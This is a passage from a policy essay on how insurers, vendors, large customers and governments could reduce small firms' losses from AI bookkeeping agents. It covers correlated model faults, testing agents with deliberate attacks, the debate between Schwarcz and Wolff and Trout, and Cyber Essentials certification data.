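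An exclusion that nobody can apply reliably is bad for a small firm. The firm has no influence over the model, and if the insurer refused a claim, the firm would need an expert to prove that the model was not at fault. For claims of this size, the insurer would do better to cover the loss whichever part failed and limit its total exposure in another way.

### Few and skewed incident records

Underwriters normally check their estimates against past losses, but records of losses from AI agents are limited. Lawsuits take years and often end in private settlements. Trout and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rarely give the cost, the figure an insurer most needs.

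The cases that become public are unusual. Rosanes mentions a solar company that is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries. He also describes Arup, an engineering firm that lost about $25 million in 2024 when criminals used AI to imitate its executives on a video call. Neither case helps an insurer price the risk of a bookkeeper's agent, because the $110 million is only a demand and the AI in the Arup case was used by the criminals. Rosanes also cites a survey by Gallagher, a broker, in which one in five insurance professionals knew of customers with AI-related losses. The survey doesn't give a rate per firm, because one professional may deal with ten customers and another with thousands.

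The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has tried to measure the trend. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents at leading AI systems roughly doubled each year, while its index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents rose about 4-fold and use about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for the company, call the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

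They are right to be cautious, and the index of use has a particular flaw when applied to agents, because it is partly based on how much text models process. An agent that reads a ledger, checks an invoice and corrects its own work may process far more text than a chatbot answering a question. As firms move from chatbots to agents, measured use rises even if they complete no more tasks, so the incident rate seems to fall.

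Trout and colleagues hope that firms will share data on AI failures more readily than data on cyberattacks, since an error rate neither helps attackers nor identifies anyone. This seems reasonable for the rate at which an agent misreads invoices. The text of a hidden instruction that tricked an agent is more sensitive, because other attackers could copy it.

### One fault at many firms

The calculations so far cover the bookkeeping firm on its own. An insurer with 10,000 such customers, each paying $3,000 a year, collects $30 million. If each customer has an independent 2% chance of a $50,000 claim that year, the insurer can expect 200 claims costing $10 million. The number of claims will rarely exceed 230.

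Now suppose one model provider introduces a fault that costs 2,500 of the 10,000 firms $50,000 each. Claims come to $125 million, more than four times the year's premiums. Doubling the number of customers wouldn't help, because it would also double the number of firms using the faulty model.

The possibility of such a loss is expensive even if the loss never happens. If the insurer puts the chance at 1% a year, the expected cost is $1.25 million, or $125 per firm. The insurer also needs access to at least $95 million, the part of the loss that premiums wouldn't cover even if it had no other claims or expenses. If investors or reinsurers want 8% a year for committing that sum, the cost is $7.6 million, or $760 per firm. Together these would add $885, or about 30%, to a $3,000 premium, compared with the 10% loading in the earlier pricing example. No one has good evidence for the 1% figure,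 and a cautious reinsurer may assume a higher one.

Trout and colleagues report a flaw that affected every agent built with Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce, and could have leaked customers' data. Researchers discovered most flaws of this kind before criminals used them on a large scale. A simultaneous loss is also less likely because providers run more than one family of models, most developers keep a rival provider's model ready as a backup, and companies fix faults quickly. A backup helps when a model stops working, but less when the model keeps running and makes mistakes that nobody notices.

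Insurers currently protect themselves with exclusions and low limits. If the insurer in the example had to pay all 2,500 firms out of a year's premiums, it could give each only $12,000. It could instead limit how many customers it accepts that use the same product or model. To do this, it needs only the product's name from each applicant and the model's name from the vendor.

The firms' own controls would also help. If each firm had capped its agent's payments at $20,000 a day and the vendor stopped the fault within a day, the 2,500 firms could lose at most $50 million in payments. That is $75 million less than before, though still more than the premiums. Insurers have an extra reason to require a payment cap because it limits their losses from rare disasters as well as ordinary claims.

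### Testing a product once for thousands of firms

Insurers have covered new hazards with very little data before. American nuclear insurers once estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, according to Trout and colleagues. The estimate in a government report of the time was once in 20,000. The insurers had engineers who inspected the plants, so their estimate wasn't a pure guess. But if an estimate for the bookkeeping firm were off by a factor of ten, its expected claims could be $18,000 a year instead of $1,800.

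Agents are easier to test than reactors because testers can make them fail on purpose, thousands of times, without hurting anyone. At 10 cents a run, 30,000 trial payments cost $3,000. Software can check most of the results because each invoice has a known correct outcome.

That cost is small when a product's customers share it. Suppose 5,000 insured bookkeepers use one agent, and the insurer tests it in six common configurations, with payment approval on or off and three levels of permissions. Four rounds of testing a year, each with 30,000 ordinary runs and 500 attacks per configuration, would cost about $73,000 in usage fees and $26,000 for specialists' time, or about $20 a year for each firm.

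Fire insurers already share costs in this way. The Insurance Services Office scores how well American communities can fight fires, based on their fire departments, water supply and emergency communications. Property insurers then use each community's score for the buildings in it. They still have to look at the building itself, just as an agent's insurer would have to check which of the six configurations the bookkeeper uses. The test wouldn't cover a firm with unusual settings, but the insurer could ask the firm to switch to a tested configuration before selling it a policy.

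Testing with deliberate attacks also makes it much easier to compare controls. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against one configuration and 5% against another. About 430 runs of each, costing $86 in total, give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With real claims, where the rates might be 2% and 1%, the insurer would need about 2,300 firms in each group for a year. The insurer can learn from the test which configuration resists attacks better, but not how often fraudsters will attack.

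### Good enough for a requirement

An insurer needs less precision to require a control than to price it. The bookkeeper's check on payments to new accounts costs $700 a year. For a potential loss of $100,000, the check is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least 0.7 percentage points. An underwriter who can't tell whether the reduction is 1 point or 1.5 would require the check either way. But with a $10,000 deductible, the insurer's expected claims would differ by $450 a year between the two.

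A block at the bank is also much easier to verify than an instruction to the agent. The bank applies the same rule every time, so one or two test payments are convincing evidence that the block works, whereas testing an instruction would take thousands of runs.

| Measure | Good enough for a requirement? | Good enough for a price? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank blocks a test payment to an unconfirmed account | Yes | No, since it doesn't show how many losses the block prevents |
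| Daily payment cap, and how often staff check the bank statement | Yes | For the largest payment loss, but not its likelihood |
| List of the agent's permissions | Yes | No |
| Share of planted errors that staff reject | Yes, as a low minimum | Only roughly |
| Attacks on several products or configurations | Yes, to rule out the weakest | For ranking them, but not for yearly losses |
| Clean runs on ordinary invoices | Yes, to rule out products that fail often | No, because costly failures are too rare |
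| Benchmark score | No | No |
| Public incident records | No, but they suggest which controls to test | No |

The small firm can supply the evidence for the first four rows itself, mostly in a few hours. For the attacks and clean runs, somebody has to test the product on behalf of all its users, and the vendor has to allow it.

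## What vendors, customers and governments could do instead or as well

Insurers can question only the firms that apply for cover, and most small firms never apply. Vendors, large customers and governments can reach some of those that don't, and may be able to install a control at lower cost. Researchers also disagree about how much to expect from insurers.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on insurers

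Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, respond to proposals to make AI companies pay for the harm their models cause. Companies that face liability buy insurance, so insurers would largely decide which safety measures were worth paying for. Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to do this badly, because of what happened in cyber insurance:

1. Firms hide most incidents, and attackers change their methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. The ransomware surge of 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise.
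2. Insurers rely on questionnaires because a proper technical assessment is expensive.
3. Since they can't tell safe customers from unsafe ones, they price by revenue and industry. A company that invests in security then pays the same premium as before.
4. A fault in one widely used model could hit many customers at once, so insurers will exclude or cap the risk.

They conclude that only rules set in advance are likely to change much, starting with duties to report harms and carry out audits and tests. A month later, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conceded that insurers might manage some AI risks well, such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. They counted agents that transfer funds incorrectly among the harder cases.

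They also admit that regulators would face many of the same problems as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. This weakens their conclusion, since a regulator that picks the wrong safeguard imposes it on everyone. Their case for compulsory reporting is stronger, because an insurer can't require reports from firms it doesn't cover.

### Trout's reply

Trout (2026) disagrees in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Cristian Trout, lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but he did this research before joining and the company did not fund it.

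Trout accepts that insurance creates moral hazard, but argues that it can still reduce harm if firms already had too little reason to be careful. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gains nothing from their safety. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood benefits when every house is safer, so it has more reason than the homeowner to pay for fire prevention.

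He thinks the leading AI developers are in a similar position to the homeowner. They are competing for an enormous market, and their safety research also benefits their competitors. Each would like the others to protect the industry's reputation. None could pay for a catastrophe, and young companies tend to neglect rare disasters. An insurer isn't competing in that market and must hold capital against large losses.

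Trout replies that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, so insurers don't have to wait for years of claims data to set prices. He adds that even a crude premium rises as a company deploys more AI, which discourages reckless expansion. He agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that the market needs help from public policy, and he wants transparency rules, clearer liability and shared incident data. The two sides therefore disagree more about what insurers would do once governments had acted than about what governments should do now.

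### How the arguments apply to a bookkeeper

Both sides write mainly about companies that develop AI. Schwarcz and Wolff's point about crude pricing applies even more strongly to small firms, many of which have paid flat premiums. Their point about assessment applies less well, because they have in mind large companies with sprawling networks. The bookkeeping firm has one agent, and a test payment takes minutes, although the firm's premium still pays for little checking. People also agree more about how to protect a payment than about how to make an AI model safe. For example, having a second person confirm a new payee was good practice long before AI agents.

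Only two of Trout's five weak incentives clearly apply to small firms that use AI agents. A small firm may be unable to repay its clients, and its owner may overlook the risk of a rare loss. But it isn't competing to build a more powerful model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurers have much less potential to reduce harm from small risks, because market forces already give firms a reason to be careful. That may overestimate the market pressure on bookkeepers, whose clients seldom know who approves the payments.

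His argument that crude premiums restrain activity mostly fails here too, because a premium based on revenue doesn't rise when a firm uses an agent more.

Rules set in advance would be hard to enforce directly on small firms. Britain alone has about 1.15 million businesses with one to nine employees, and no regulator could check the agent settings at each of them. A regulator could more easily check the products these businesses rent.

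### Safer settings from the vendor

The vendor could deliver the bookkeeping agent with its riskiest abilities switched off. The agent could not delete ledger entries, add payees or pay a new account until a second person confirmed the action. Logging would be on from the first day, and the agent would stop when its usage fees reached a modest cap.

This would save a lot of repeated work. By the earlier estimate, an office manager needs seven hours, or $245, to set up six basic controls. If the vendor spent 1,000 hours at $150 an hour building them into the product, the cost would be $30 for each of 5,000 customers. The office manager would still need two hours, or $70, to choose the caps and write down how to stop the agent. The total would be $100 a firm instead of $245, and owners who would never have thought of the controls would get them too.

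Vendors have reasons to resist making agents ask for approval by default. An agent that keeps stopping for approval looks worse in a sales demonstration, and the vendor may bear little of the loss when a payment goes wrong. A badly chosen default, such as asking for approval of every payment, can also lead staff to approve requests without reading them.

Safe defaults also cost money to use each year. For an insured firm on a flat premium, the check on new accounts costs far more than it saves, so the owner may switch it off after a busy month. A vendor has little reason to stop her, but an insurer that would pay for the loss could require her to leave the check on as a condition of cover.

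There is little public evidence on which settings agent vendors now switch on by default. KBY Technologies' *Cyber Essentials Compatible Managed Service* describes a British badge, announced in December 2026, for outsourced IT services that assessors have checked against Cyber Essentials. The badge covers one named service and does not certify the customer. With a similar badge for AI agents, a bookkeeper could see which controls come switched on without having to understand how they work.

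### What customers can demand

A large customer can make a control a condition of a contract. Figures for Cyber Essentials give a rough idea of how often this happens, because applicants say why they want the certificate. CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, reproduces the government's counts of these reasons in *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). The totals below cover the year to June 2026.

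| Reason for seeking the certificate | Certificates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To give customers confidence | 18,301 | 40% |
| To improve security generally | 13,765 | 30% |
| A commercial contract required it | 5,736 | 12% |
| A government contract required it | 5,291 | 11% |
| A regulator required it | 1,347 | 3% |
| An insurer required it | 894 | 2% |
| Other, including grants | 813 | 2% |

Contracts prompted about 12 times as many Cyber Essentials certificates as insurers did. This ratio understates insurers' influence on security, because they usually ask for particular controls rather than this certificate. It probably understates customers' influence too, since a firm that certifies to reassure customers may be responding to an expectation that isn't written into a contract. Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, reports that no organisation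 gave a customer's request as its reason for certifying. However, that reason has had no entries since 2024, and CyberSmart suggests that the available options changed.

Large customers can also pass requirements down their supply chains. The Ministry of Defence's *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026) tells suppliers to set suitable deadlines for their subcontractors. More than 230 businesses have signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to requiring Cyber Essentials from suppliers where the risk warrants it.

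Demands of this kind can be too expensive for a small firm. The international security standard ISO 27001 costs a micro business around £6,000, according to *How do you become cyber certified* by ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' body. Such demands can also add paperwork without replacing any. In the official evaluation of Cyber Essentials, some certified firms complained that customers still sent them the full security questionnaire.

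The bookkeeper's small clients don't write security clauses into contracts, but the agent pays out their money, so they have a good reason to ask whether a second person confirms a new account before the agent sends money to it. A professional body could require its members to answer that question in their standard letter to clients. That requirement could reach firms with no large customers.

### How Cyber Essentials works

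Cyber Essentials, a scheme owned by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), combines a government baseline with insurance. Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that government specialists investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of just five controls would have stopped each attack. The scheme started in 2014 with those five, which include firewalls and software updates.

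For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire, a board member or equivalent signs the answers, and an assessor marks them. The stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests of the firm's systems. The basic certificate lasts a year and starts at £320 plus VAT, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*. In November 2026 the government cut the price by 75% for small and medium-sized firms, to between £80 and £125 plus VAT. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) adds that businesses that signed the pledge can refer groups of small suppliers for free certification, in some cases with a free adviser.

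A certified organisation with turnover under £20 million is also entitled to free cyber insurance. The firm gets this insurance by having its controls certified, whereas an ordinary insurer asks for controls before it sells a policy. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, from the company that runs the scheme, gives a limit of only £25,000, including specialist help after an incident. Even if the policy covered an AI agent's mistaken payment, it would not fully replace the $40,000 that the bookkeeper might lose to a fraudster.

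Few small firms take part. CyberSmart divides the certificates issued in the year to June 2026 by the number of businesses with employees:

| Size of business | Certificates | Share of businesses | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 employees) | 16,555 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 16,237 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 9,151 | 24% | 20% |
| Large (250 or more) | 4,302 | 52% | 46% |

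The shares are probably a little too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates. Even on these figures, several times as many micro businesses have stand-alone cyber insurance as hold a certificate. The November discount will test whether price was deterring micro businesses. A certificate already cost much less than most insurance at £320, so lack of awareness may matter more.

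### What the official evaluation found

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Of the holders, 82% were confident the controls protected them against common threats, and 85% said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. About three-quarters had taken further security measures.

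These are opinions, and the evaluation did not measure attacks or survey firms before and after certification. The bodies that sell certificates sent holders the survey link, so satisfied customers may have been more likely to reply. Organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their security as those that had, which suggests that confidence is a poor measure of security.

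Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme. If so, certification mostly identified firms that were already careful. Pye Tait Consulting suspects that some holders were overconfident, and several interviewees said the process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. Certification plausibly improved some firms and only recognised what others would have done anyway, but the survey can't show how many were in each group.

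### Where the 92% comes from

The government's preferred evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The minister Feryal Clark told the scheme's tenth anniversary event in October 2024 that the government could "now prove" that the scheme improved security (*Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance, and Anne W gives no claim rates, number of firms or method for it. An earlier figure, based on 2022 claims, was an 80% reduction compared with uncertified organisations that held the same policy.

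Using the same policy for certified and uncertified firms is a sensible start, but the two groups probably still differ in three ways. Careful firms are more likely to certify. Uncertified firms presumably had to seek out the cover, and firms often do that after an incident. A firm that got its policy free with a certificate may forget it has the policy, or may claim on a larger one instead.

Together these could account for much of the gap. Suppose the five controls halve a firm's incidents, the firms that certify would have had 60% fewer incidents than the others anyway, and they are only 40% as likely to claim for an incident. Their claim rate would then be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the other group's, or 92% lower, although the controls prevented only half of their incidents.

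These numbers are invented, and the true effect of the controls could be larger or smaller, though it is unlikely to be zero. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which the five controls dealt with 99% of the weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet, but closing weaknesses doesn't necessarily prevent losses.

IASME and the insurer could use records they already have to check whether certified firms claim less because they were more careful to begin with. About a quarter of applicants certify because a contract requires it, so these firms are less likely to be unusually careful than those that volunteer. If their claim rate were as low as that of similar volunteers, carefulness would be a less convincing explanation for the 92% figure. The government could run a better test with the free places for suppliers. If more firms want places than can have them, it could choose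 by lottery and, a year later, compare the firms that got places with those that didn't.

### Adding AI agents to the baseline

Like insurers' usual cyber conditions, the five controls do little about an agent's own mistakes. The government could add a few questions for firms that use agents about what the agent can change, who approves payments to new accounts and how to stop the agent. It could choose these questions by repeating the original method and looking for the controls that would have stopped real losses, this time at small firms.

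The answers could still go out of date, because Cyber Essentials assesses a firm as it was on the day of the certificate, according to IASME's *Important Update*. The list of questions would also have to stay short, since each extra question makes the certificate less attractive to firms, most of which don't want it yet.

### Liability and reporting rules

Governments can also help insurers by clarifying who pays for an agent's mistakes. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), which deals with American law, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Trout favours strict liability for catastrophes, because insurers could then concentrate on preventing accidents rather than winning lawsuits.

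He points to the workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, which made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices were also improving, so the decline wasn't all due to the laws. The comparison also fits small deployers badly because the bookkeeper doesn't control the model the way an employer controlled the factory floor.

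For her, a useful rule would divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. The vendor would cover the loss if the agent paid a new account even though the approval setting was on, and the firm would cover it if it had switched the setting off. A claims adjuster could settle many cases by checking one line of the log, without working out whether the model or the vendor's software made the error. The vendor would also have a reason to make the setting reliable.

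Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive and that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. She hopes that insurers' reluctance to cover AI will push the industry towards safety standards instead. But Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who supported the directive, warns in the same article that small European companies, which mostly use AI built by others, could lose out if insurers lead and cover becomes unaffordable.

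Reporting rules would help with the shortage of data. Schwarcz and Wolff regret that the United States waited until 2022 to pass a general reporting law for cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, two decades after California first made companies disclose data breaches. California's 2025 AI law requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, but neither it nor the 2022 law would produce a record of smaller losses, such as a bookkeeper losing $40,000.

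A vendor could report errors for all its customers. Requiring every small firm to report its own would be a heavy burden, and many would ignore the requirement. The vendor could publish, for example, how many payments its agents made each quarter, how many its customers later reversed as errors, and whether the approval setting was on. These counts would miss errors that nobody noticed, but insurers could use them to compare products. Regulators would need to define an error, because otherwise the vendor with the narrowest definition would look safest.

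### Who could install each control most cheaply

For the bookkeeping firm, the cheapest arrangement divides most controls between two parties. One builds the control and the other keeps it working.

| Control | Cheapest party to install it | What the firm still has to do | What an insurer could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Vendor, as the default | Decide when to widen them | An alert when they change |
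| Approval of payments to new accounts | Bank or vendor, as a block | Phone the supplier, about 20 hours a year | A condition that the check stays on |
| Cap on usage fees | Vendor | Choose the amount | Little |
| Cap on daily payments | Bank | Choose the amount | A maximum, which also limits losses from a shared fault |
| Logs | Vendor | Read a sample each month | A list of facts to keep for claims |
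| A way to stop the agent | Vendor, as a single off switch | Practise using it | A helpline during an incident |
| Tested backup | Vendor, as an automatic copy | Restore it twice a year | A request for proof at renewal |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Vendor and model provider | Choose a product that has it | Comparisons of products, and a lower price for safer ones |

Other parties can install each of these controls more cheaply than an insurer can. An insurer is more useful for controls that take up the firm's time every week, because a vendor's default or a yearly certificate does little to stop an owner from abandoning them. An insurer that covers customers of several vendors can also compare those customers' losses, which no single vendor or customer can do. It is also the only one of these parties whose business is to pay when the controls fail.

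A vendor could work with an insurer to include cover in the agent's subscription, much as Cyber Essentials includes it with a certificate. Suppose the policy pays up to $20,000 per firm and applies only while the approval setting is on. If each firm then has a 1% chance each year of making a full $20,000 claim, expected claims are $200 per firm per year. At a loss ratio of 60%, the premium would be $333 a year, or about $28 a month. Every customer would have some cover without applying for it, and the insurer would need to test only one product.

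The drawback is accumulation risk, the chance that many customers claim at once. With 5,000 customers, the insurer would collect about $1.7 million a year, but a faulty update that hit all of them could cost it $100 million. It would have to cap its total payout or find a reinsurer willing to take the rest. With a cap of $10 million, each firm would get $2,000 after such a failure, even though the firms could have done almost nothing to prevent it.
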